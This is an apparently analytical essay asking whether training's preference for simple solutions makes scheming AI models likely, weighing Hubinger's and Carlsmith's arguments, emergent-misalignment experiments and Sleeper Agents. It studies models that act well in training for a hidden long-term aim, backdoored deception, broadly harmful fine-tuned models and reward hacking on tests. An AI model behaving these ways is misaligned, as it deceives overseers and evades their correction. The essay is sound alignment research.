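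A curriculum, which presents easier examples first, can replace some of this help. For parity, the easier examples are strings with few ones. Suppose the parity depends on ten of the bits, and each bit in the string is 1 with probability 10%. If we write 0 as 1 and 1 as −1, the product of the parity and a bit averages 0.134 if the bit is relevant and 0.086 if it is not. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, both averages would be 0. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) uses this difference to find the relevant bits, and *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that starting with such strings helps.

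Real tasks may also rarely resemble parity. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity. The image results support this view, but the results for tables show that some common tasks involve abrupt changes. A preference for short programs could therefore still be a fair rule of thumb for many natural tasks, but it has too many exceptions to rely on without looking at the task and the network.

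### Short goals that training may not reach

Hubinger looks for the shortest goal that earns high reward. But even if a schemer's goal has the shortest description, that alone is not enough to make training likely to produce it. The network must also be able to represent the goal and act on it, enough parameter settings must implement it, and gradient descent must be able to find one of them.

A goal that raises reward a little at each stage as it develops may be easier to learn than one that has a shorter description but helps only when complete. Scheming might be of the second kind, since a long-term goal gives a model no reason to behave well in training until the model understands that good behaviour serves that goal. Nobody has measured whether this is an obstacle in practice. The intended goal could also be hard to reach, so the failures in this section aren't evidence that training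 favours either scheming or the intended goal.

The starting point of training may matter as much for goals as it does for parity. Developers usually shape a model's behaviour after pretraining, when it already has many concepts and skills. Training could then easily produce a goal that uses those concepts, even if its full description is long, yet fail to produce a goal with a shorter description.

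## Whether a learned goal has a complexity of its own

If a model already has the concept of honesty, making it pursue honesty may take very few additional bits, even if the concept takes many. The complexity of a goal therefore depends on what else the model contains. It also depends on whether anything inside the model is separate enough from the rest to count as its goal.

### A sum of three parts

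In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger estimates the complexity of a model as

world model + optimisation procedure + goal.

He assumes the first two terms are the same for schemers and for models with the intended goal, so only the last term affects the comparison.

Kolmogorov complexity obeys a similar rule, with one correction. Call the three parts W, O and G. Apart from a term that grows at most logarithmically,

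K(W, O, G) = K(W) + K(O | W) + K(G | W, O).

The last term is a conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal given the world model and the optimisation procedure. Using K(G) instead would double-count the information the goal shares with the world model.

The correction can be large. Suppose a world model contains a 200-bit concept of gold coins and a 5,000-bit concept of following instructions, and that "bring about as much as possible of the following" takes 60 bits. Written from scratch, the coin goal takes 260 bits and the instruction goal takes 5,060. If a goal can instead refer to any concept in the world model with 20 bits, both goals take 80 bits.

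Carlsmith uses this point against large estimates of the schemer's advantage. A schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to play along with training, so those concepts add to its complexity too.

The equation holds for any three objects, but a network might not consist of three such objects. Applying it to a network means assuming that knowing, planning and wanting are separate parts, and that the goal sits in one place where another goal could replace it. Carlsmith doubts that models would differ only in such a "goal slot" if their goal-directedness is messy, meaning that the parts are not clearly separated.

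The assumption that both kinds of model share W and O is also open to doubt. In a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Robert Kirk points out that a long-term goal is useful only to a model that can represent the distant future and plan for it. A model with the intended goal might do well in training with a simpler world model and planner.

### Pointing at a concept

Hubinger sometimes describes a goal as a pointer, a short instruction such as "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept in the world model. Carlsmith asks why pointing at a complex concept should take more bits than pointing at a simple one. In his example, wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to represent than pleasure, but once a model has both concepts, "go for that" seems equally long for either.

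As one possible answer, he imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with the simplest first. Pleasure takes 23 parameters and is number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is number 125,355. Writing 15 takes 4 bits and writing 125,355 takes 17, so pointing to the more complex concept takes only 13 more bits.

Carlsmith thinks the same picture probably gives the best version of the simplicity argument. If the intended goal is number 12,634 on the list and any of the first 100 concepts could motivate a schemer, the schemer's pointer is at least 7 bits shorter. But this depends on how the model orders its concepts. An efficient code gives the shortest pointers to the items used most often, which may not be the simplest. A model that has spent its training following instructions might have a very short pointer to what the user wants.

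Kirk used the pointer picture to argue against Hubinger's conclusion. To do well in training, a schemer needs a specification of the training objective in its world model and some way of referring to it. A model with the intended goal could use that same reference as its goal, so its goal would be about as short as the schemer's.

Hubinger's answer, which persuaded Kirk, is that a very strong bias towards simplicity might shrink the world model to little more than the laws of physics. The model would compute everything else at run time, including what its developers want. Its weights would then contain no concept of the training objective for a goal to refer to, and a model with the intended goal would have to encode that goal in full.

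But such a world model would contain no concept of gold coins either, so the simplest long-term goal would be something easy to state in physical terms. Carlsmith draws the same consequence from a strong preference for simple goals. If "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal, training should produce schemers with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. He finds this hard to believe. This result could be avoided if concepts that matter in training become easier to pursue, but the intended goal and reward would then become easier to pursue too, because they matter in training more than almost anything else.

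Current language models are also very unlike Hubinger's limiting case. They store many facts in their weights, and a network with a fixed number of layers could not derive coins or instructions from physics in a single pass.

### One behaviour, many goals

Even if a model's total complexity is fixed, the share that belongs to its goal may not be. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for the problem of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Let π be the person's behaviour in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π when p(R) = π.

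Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. So if someone picks a reward function compatible with a person's behaviour and maximises it on that person's behalf, the result could be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve this problem. For example, the shortest program for a coin collector's behaviour might be 10,000 bits long. The pairs below all produce exactly that behaviour, though their sizes are made up.

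| Planner | Reward | Bits in planner | Bits in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, with some typical mistakes | Coins are good | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Behaves like the collector whatever the reward | Always 0 | 10,000 | Almost none |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the collector does, otherwise 0 | About 50 | 10,000 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the collector does, otherwise 0 | About 50 | 10,000 |
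| Reverses the sign of the reward, then pursues it with the same mistakes | Coins are bad | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the middle three rows degenerate. These are always among the simplest compatible pairs. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward gives π, so π needs at most a few bits more than the simplest compatible pair. Each degenerate pair consists of π and a few fixed instructions, so it needs at most a few bits more than π. Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish a reward from its exact opposite, because the two minus signs in the last row add very little to a program.

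They acknowledge that this requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which such operations can be written briefly. An appendix extends the results to measures of complexity that include computation time.

They also argue, less formally, that the pair most people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's planner must include such details. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked.

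This second, informal argument is weaker than the proof. It shows that human behaviour is complicated, but not that the shortest program for it lacks a planner and a reward. Every degenerate pair contains a program for π, and the shortest such program may work by applying the person's real planner to their real reward. The correct pair would then be slightly simpler than the degenerate ones. The pair with the opposite sign would still differ from the correct pair by only a few bits, and a change of programming language can reverse a difference of that size.

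The ambiguity doesn't affect prediction if the whole of π is known, because all the pairs predict the same actions. It matters when someone wants to satisfy the person's preferences. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* likewise distinguishes ascribing preferences to predict people from ascribing them to find out what people want.

Hubinger's argument starts only from behaviour in training and uses the simplicity of a goal to predict what the model will do elsewhere. In the table, the reward accounts for anything from almost none of the bits to almost all of them, so "the simplest goal that fits" has no definite meaning until the planner is fixed. Hubinger fixes the planner by assuming that all the models share one optimisation procedure. His comparison is meaningful if that is true of real networks, but otherwise complexity can shift between the goal term and the planner.

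Unlike the person in this problem, a network has weights that researchers can inspect, and these determine the mechanism that behaviour alone leaves open. If a network contained one component that scored outcomes and another that chose the action with the best score, it would divide naturally into a reward and a planner. Whether networks contain such components is an empirical question.

### Represented goals, ascribed goals and habits

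Some evidence suggests that models represent where their goal is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal square. The researchers could decode a coarse map of the agent's and the goal's positions from the model's internal activity, and the agent's actions broadly fitted this map. When the model reasoned, information about the next move replaced the map.

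A model can represent a destination without having it as a goal of its own. The goal's position changes from grid to grid, so the weights can't store it, and the model has to work it out from each input. The weights must instead store a tendency to go to whatever the task marks as the goal. The description length of that tendency does not depend on how complicated the destination is.

A different view is that having a goal means behaving in a way that the goal predicts well. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. Given a utility function U, which scores outcomes, they predict that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

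e^(β · expected U),

where β sets how reliably the agent pursues U. This is the most random behaviour that achieves a given level of success. The agent's goal-directedness towards U is the average gain in the logarithm of the predicted probability, compared with guessing uniformly, for whichever β predicts best.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts the 80% rate. The average natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's choice is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

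A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity of sign. Their reward for "doing what the collector does" also has an equivalent here, since every deterministic agent gets the maximum score if the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing which variables the utility function may depend on. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but that would require a measure of a goal's complexity.

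An agent's behaviour may also fit a goal it was not trained to pursue. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region, which the researchers widened from one square to four. As the region grew, the agent's goal-directedness towards its actual reward fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Its goal-directedness towards the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and this behaviour also fit the goal of reaching only those squares.

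The measure depends on the situations in which researchers observe the agent, and two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might eventually give a more robust answer.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Their main argument is that the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese in a maze may want cheese, this piece of cheese, cheese now or relief from hunger. Each added detail makes the goal's description longer, but the mouse's behaviour doesn't show which description is right. They also point out that a mouse might search only for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, then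 the maze partly determines what the mouse is looking for.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals in weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Unless the two tasks are so alike that one network solves both, anyone with the weights can run the network on each task and see which it gets right, so the weights do contain the information that the classifiers failed to extract.

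A model's goals might also consist of many separate tendencies, each active in some contexts. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task without representing a specific goal. A language model might similarly have learned to be polite to customers, careful with files and persistent with failing tests, with no single aim behind these habits. Its "goal" would then be a long list of conditions and responses, which a short summary such as "be helpful" would only approximate. Replacing one such goal with another would mean changing many parts of the network, so the length of the summary would be a poor measure of the complexity of the change.

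### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to identify the mechanisms a network contains. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits all of a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank in each. A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread over several layers, and a successful decomposition would collect those weights into one component.

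The method applies minimum description length to the mechanisms a network uses on each input. If a component implemented a goal, its total rank would be a measure of that goal's complexity given the rest of the network. Researchers could then compare two goals without translating either into a programming language.

The original method worked on three toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. It needed a full copy of the network's memory for every component, and it was very sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of rank 1:

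W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

A small trained function predicts how much each piece matters for a given input. The method then randomly shrinks the pieces predicted not to matter, each by a different amount, and checks that the output stays the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms in harder toy models, but it splits a mechanism that spans several layers into several pieces, which someone still has to group.

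Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to a real language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides shrinking at random, this version searches for the combination that damages the output most. The pieces it found were mostly interpretable, and the researchers used them to change how the model predicts emoticons. A model with a trillion parameters is about 15,000 times larger than this one, and Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say that decomposing large models takes vast amounts of computation. They propose finding only the components that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else as one large remainder. Someone looking for a goal could choose inputs on which the goal should affect the answer.

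Two difficulties would remain even with unlimited computation. First, these methods find the mechanisms that a network uses on a particular dataset, so if a schemer's plans became active only in situations missing from the dataset, the weights responsible could end up in the remainder. Second, the methods rely on a particular view of what makes a mechanism simple, and the researchers who decomposed the language model say they are not confident that they chose the best one.

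### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Research on emergent misalignment comes closest to measuring a goal-like property. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this. Both "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" fit the training data, and the models often learned the broader tendency.

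Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect more cleanly with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains an addition to them:

W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, an addition of rank 1 has 10,000 adjustable numbers, against 25 million in the table. A single addition of rank 1 was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. At 16 bits per number, this puts an upper limit of about 160,000 bits on the complexity of the new disposition given the original model, for a table of that size.

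In a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), the same group asked why training produced the broad tendency. They first had to create models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, which they did by penalising changes in the model's answers on other subjects, measured by KL divergence from the original model. They then compared the narrow and general solutions for LoRA updates of rank 1 and rank 32, and for steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a network's internal activity.

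The general solution was more efficient in the sense that Varma and colleagues used for circuits, because it achieved a lower loss on the medical training data for a given norm. It was also more stable, because adding noise to the update raised its loss less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the general one.

Conditional complexity could explain this. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text by and about malicious people, so it probably already represents harmfulness in general. The general solution only has to strengthen that representation, while the narrow solution also has to detect whether the question is medical. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found support for this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Models fine-tuned on different harmful data had very similar internal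 directions for misalignment, and removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others.

However, the comparison is biased toward the general solution. Ordinary training only minimizes the loss on the medical data, while the narrow solution must also satisfy the penalty. If training works well, this extra requirement can only raise that loss or leave it unchanged. The stability results are more informative because nothing in the set-up guarantees them.

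The small norm probably doesn't come from weight decay. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a separate study of narrow harmful data, used rank-32 LoRA updates and a single pass through 4,100 examples in batches of 16, or about 256 steps. The learning rate fell steadily from 10⁻⁴ to zero and the weight decay was 0.01, so decay shrank the weights by only about 0.01% over the whole run. With settings like these, any preference for small updates must come mainly from gradient descent, which starts from an update of zero and has few steps in which to move far.

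These experiments are good evidence that the difficulty of giving a model a new disposition depends on what the model already represents, and that norm and stability can track this difficulty. They don't measure the complexity of a goal, because a model with a general tendency to sound malicious would give the same harmful answers on many subjects and need not be planning towards anything. The models weren't scheming, because the training data rewarded their harmful answers directly. A schemer would have to behave well in training for the sake of a later aim, and adding that to a model could be much harder or easier than making it openly harmful.

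## Which notion an argument about goals needs

The emergent misalignment experiments measured simplicity by the norm and stability of an update, while Hubinger's argument measures it by the length of a goal's description. An argument that predicts goals from simplicity could use either of these, or another measure, as long as it uses the same one throughout. To support a conclusion about schemers, the measure has to meet five requirements:

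- Its definition doesn't refer to how likely training is to return a solution. Otherwise the argument is circular.
- Training favours solutions that count as simple by this measure.
- It can give different scores to two solutions that behave identically on the training data.
- It is precise enough to detect the difference between the goals, which may be only a few dozen bits.
- It applies to goals, or to whole models in a way that lets us trace a difference to their goals.

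We can define every measure in the table without knowing what training produces, so none of them makes the argument circular. The last row is for goals that form late in training, and it measures how little the model's behaviour has to change from its pretrained state.

| Measure | Does training favour it? | Can it separate solutions that agree in training? | Can it resolve a few dozen bits? | Does it apply to goals? |
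|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Partial evidence, from compression methods and small networks | Yes, if their functions differ elsewhere | No, the choice of language can reverse the order | Yes, once someone writes the goal as a program |
| Circuit size | Indirect evidence only | Yes, if their functions differ elsewhere | No, the known link to weights holds only to within a square | Only if the goal is a separate circuit |
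| Parameter-space volume | Roughly, in small networks | Yes, if their functions differ elsewhere | In principle, but nobody can measure it in large models | To whole models |
| Minimum description length | Partly, when features compete | Only through the bits for the model | Depends on the code | To whole models |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Yes for Bayesian learners with enough data, unclear for SGD | Yes | No, it ignores constant factors | To whole models |
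| Flatness | Yes, to a degree that depends on the optimiser and step size | Yes | Unknown, since no formula turns flatness into odds | To whole models |
| Weight norm | Yes with weight decay, sometimes the opposite without it | Yes | Unknown, for the same reason | To whole models and fine-tuning updates |
| Compressibility | In some experiments with regularisation | Yes | No, compressors are too imprecise | To whole models and fine-tuning updates |
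| Closeness to the pretrained model | Yes for reinforcement learning, in simple cases | Not on training inputs alone | In principle, for visible behaviour | To behaviour, not directly to goals |

No measure meets all five requirements, though some of the failures are worse than others.

Volume comes closest to making the argument circular, because it is itself a probability. It is the probability that random parameters compute a given function, which can differ from the probability that training finds that function, so Mingard's group could compare the two experimentally. If training sampled functions exactly in proportion to their volume, the two probabilities would be equal, and calling a high-volume function "simple" would add nothing. Someone would still have to show that schemers fill more of parameter space, which doesn't follow from gold coins being a simple idea.

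Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and volume can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function, but a schemer that acts exactly like a model with the intended goal on every input does no extra harm unless further training changes it. Schemers are dangerous because they would act differently in situations that training didn't include, and these measures can detect that difference.

The LLC has the best theoretical link to what a learner chooses, although that link is for an ideal Bayesian learner. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies this theory to human values. As with minimum description length, a simple solution can beat a complex one that fits better until there is enough data. If the complex solution's LLC is 100 higher and its loss is 0.0001 lower per example, the learner needs about 17 million examples to prefer it, because that is where 0.0001 · n overtakes 100 · ln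 n. The paper argues that many datasets meant to teach a complicated system of human values may therefore lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives. This goes further than Hubinger's argument, which compares only models that do equally well in training. But nobody has measured the LLCs of a model with human values and its simplistic alternative.

A simplicity measure is hard to apply to goals even when a system contains an explicit objective. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 post by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, describes hypothetical hospital software that prompts a language model for many possible plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the software picks the plan with the lowest score. We could measure the classifier's description length, but the software's behaviour also depends on which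 plans the language model proposes. Belrose and Pope expect that with a huge number of plans, the software would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, and would not plot to prevent lawsuits. The part of a system that scores outcomes can therefore be simpler or more complex than the goal that best predicts the system's behaviour. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals explain a lot of human behaviour, such as buying a ticket to New York because one wants to go there. If future systems plan as people do, the description length of an explicit goal would be more informative.

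### Programs of any length, or one fixed circuit

Belrose and Pope wrote their post to rebut the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than other models. They show that the same reasoning fails for ordinary learning. In one experiment, a network was trained on 992 addition problems, out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems get most of the others wrong. Counting the functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks do generalise.

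Hubinger replied in the comments that this parody counts the wrong things. A universal machine fed random bits runs a given k-bit program with probability 2⁻ᵏ, whatever bits come after the program. Suppose the rule for addition takes 100 bits, while memorising the training problems takes 200 bits plus another 1,000 to fix the answers to all other problems. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of the second type, each with probability 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, so their total probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰. The rule has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as all the memorising programs combined.

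The same calculation can favour schemers. Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify the intended goal, 20 bits to specify that a goal is long-term, and 25 more to specify which long-term goal it is. Any particular schemer's goal then takes 45 bits, so it is less likely than the intended goal. But if every choice of the last 25 bits gives a goal that motivates scheming, all schemers together have a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about a thousand times that of the intended goal. Hubinger offers this case as a concession, because he thinks the simplest goal for a schemer is probably shorter than the intended one.

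Adding up the probabilities of the whole class is better than comparing only the simplest goal of each kind, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the last 25 bits can be anything. If only one choice in a million gives a workable long-term goal, the schemers' total probability falls to about 2⁻⁴⁰, and the intended goal is a thousand times more likely.

Belrose rejects the whole approach because, she says, deep learning searches over the parameters of a single circuit with fixed structure, size and running time, not over programs or circuits of varying lengths. She concludes that theories penalising program length, circuit size or running time don't apply. Hubinger agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is badly wrong about neural networks in some respects, but he thinks it captures some important facts about how they generalise. He mainly uses it to check a style of reasoning,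 much as a proof checker catches conclusions that don't follow from their assumptions but can't tell whether the assumptions are true. He thinks the parody would have failed such a check. Belrose replied that an obviously incorrect formalism is much worse than none.

Hubinger also said that the formalism is easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example. Let every program be a string of exactly 10,000 bits, make all such strings equally likely, and let the machine ignore whatever comes after the end of the program. A 100-bit rule then takes up 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the strings, just as before. We can handle the fixed running time by excluding programs that take too long. So a fixed size does not by itself remove the preference for short programs. Whether a network has this preference depends on whether its parameters resemble the bits in this example, so that a short program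 leaves most of them free. Bushnaq conjectured something similar for some architectures but could not prove it. In ordinary transformers, it fails for parity, which is a short program.

Belrose's best reply appeals to biases that researchers have found in real networks. Networks favour functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, but a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues suggest that it could escape. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement.

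This is the right kind of argument, because it starts from a property of networks and applies it to schemers. But a small change in the text can be a large change inside a trained model. A chatbot will explain how to kill a process on a computer and refuse to explain how to kill a neighbour, though the two requests differ by only a few words. Training routinely produces sharp distinctions like this, and a model can get around the limits on depth by writing out a chain of thought. The bias towards smooth functions therefore doesn't yet show that training disfavours schemers.

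Hubinger prefers experiments to theory on this question too. He cites his *Sleeper Agents* project, in which researchers trained models to hide a bad behaviour. Further training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Another commenter objected that deception the researchers had trained in provides very little evidence about whether training would produce it naturally, and Hubinger accepted that the result was not definitive.

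### What 50 bits are worth

Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He estimates that even a whole concept such as honesty should take at most about a million parameters, if 1% of such a model stores at least 10,000 concepts like it.

Saving fifty parameters matters very little if a simpler goal helps only by leaving more parameters for other tasks. Suppose the loss is proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters. Adding fifty parameters to a trillion would then lower the loss by about five parts in a trillion. The random choice of training examples would have a far larger effect on the loss.

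But if training samples by volume and every bit halves the volume, a 50-bit advantage means odds of

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ to 1.

The same difference between two goals is negligible on one account of simplicity and overwhelming on the other.

| Notion | What a 50-bit advantage amounts to |
|---|---|
| Parameters left for other tasks | 50 in a trillion |
| Volume, if training samples by it | Odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
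| LLC | No difference if it is a constant factor in the volume, or a difference of 2.5 if it comes from the exponent at a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰ |
| Compressed size | About one part in 70 billion, at 3.6 bits for each of a trillion parameters |

Hubinger compares the simplest goals, which assumes that a model's probability depends directly on its simplicity. Carlsmith does not take this for granted. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how a difference in bits affects the odds that training produces each goal, rather than about how complex the goals are. Suppose the probability of a goal is proportional to 2^(−αK), as in the discussion of volume. With α = 1, a 50-bit advantage gives the odds above. With α = 0.1 the odds are 32 to 1, and with α = 0.01 they are about 1.4 to 1. Nobody has measured α for goals in large models.

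There may also be no single α. The conversion from bits to volume fails for programs that store information redundantly. In Murfet's example, a longer program fills more of parameter space than a shorter one. Fifty bits is also only an upper bound on the difference, so the true odds could be much closer to even.

Theorems that relate two measures rarely help when the gap between two goals is only 50 bits. If the measures agree to within c bits, as with a change of programming language, the two goals' scores can each shift by c bits in opposite directions, so the 50-bit advantage is sure to survive only if c is below 25. Theorems about ratios, such as Musat's, have the same problem, because if two measures agree to within 1%, the scores of two 10,000-bit goals can each be off by 100 bits, which is enough to reverse the advantage.

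A constant of 1,000 bits would leave at least 8,000 bits of a 10,000-bit gap. But a gap that large is plausible mainly if the model has to encode the intended goal from scratch. If the model already has the relevant concepts and only has to point to one of them, Carlsmith's estimate applies. The theorems are therefore least useful for models that already represent what their developers want, as current language models largely do.

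### Closeness to the pretrained model

Hubinger says he is most worried about deception that arises after pretraining, and thinks it unlikely in a model trained only to predict text. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, suggests that a system's final goals may depend on the "prior" over goals that pretraining creates. If goals form this late, a comparison between them should start from a model that can already imitate many kinds of people and characters, rather than from random parameters. It should measure how far training must move that model to produce each goal.

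Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities for each output, π gives the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution, which gives an output y a probability proportional to

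π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward. If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ratio between their probabilities stays exactly as it was in the starting model.

Suppose a pretrained model behaves like an honest assistant a thousand times as often as it behaves like a schemer, and the two earn equal rewards. The ideal solution keeps the thousand-to-one ratio, regardless of which has the shorter program. Belrose and Pope describe this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. We can estimate the prior by sampling from the pretrained model before further training, so using it to predict the result isn't circular. But it doesn't explain why pretraining made one character more likely than the other.

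A difference in reward can easily outweigh the prior. With β = 0.01, a reward that is higher by 0.35 offsets a 50-bit disadvantage, because exp(35) is about 2⁵⁰. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that if the reward is flawed, the intended motivations may not earn the most reward. For example, a programming task may reward code that cheats on its tests. The post also predicts that the influence of pretraining will fade as developers use more reinforcement learning. In the ideal solution, pretraining's influence on the relative probability of two behaviours fades only if they earn different rewards.

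Reinforcement learning seems to favour nearby solutions even without the penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Suppose the task is to respond to a picture of a 4 with any even digit, and the starting model says "4" with probability 40%, "8" with 10% and an odd digit with 50%. Discarding the wrong answers leaves "4" at 80% and "8" at 20%. Of all the solutions that are always correct, this is the closest to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 1 bit. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that happens to answer "8" every time would move the model 3.3 bits away.

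Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect solution if the reward is either 0 or 1 and the set of solutions the model can represent is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Real networks don't satisfy the convexity condition in general.

To measure forgetting, the researchers trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothes, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. The drop in its accuracy on clothes depended almost entirely on how far its outputs for the digits had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across supervised training and reinforcement learning. When the researchers used the supervised labels closest to the starting model's own answers, the network forgot even less than it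 did with reinforcement learning. In experiments with a language model of 3 billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. In the small network, three measures of the distance between the old and new weights explained only 34% to 58% of the variation. A model's behaviour can therefore change little while its weights move a long way, or the reverse. Anyone who argues from closeness to the pretrained model has to specify whether they mean closeness in behaviour or in weights.

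Later tests found a weaker relation between KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent and varied tasks, and reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting. They argue that divergence on the new task indicates forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar.

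These results mostly weaken the claim that KL predicts forgetting. The argument about goals depends on a separate claim, that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* supports that claim, since reinforcement learning also produced smaller divergences than supervised training there.

The preference may not take exactly the form that Shenfeld and colleagues describe. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Without a KL penalty, this model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In the digit example, it would always say "4", which is 1.3 bits from the starting model instead of 1. In both analyses, training favours what the starting model already tends to do, but less likely solutions survive only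 in Shenfeld and colleagues' analysis. A schemer that starts out a thousand times less likely than an honest assistant would keep its small share in their analysis and disappear in Cheng and Huang's.

Cheng and colleagues also compared a language model's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on maths, with 16 attempts per question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts. These strategies aren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

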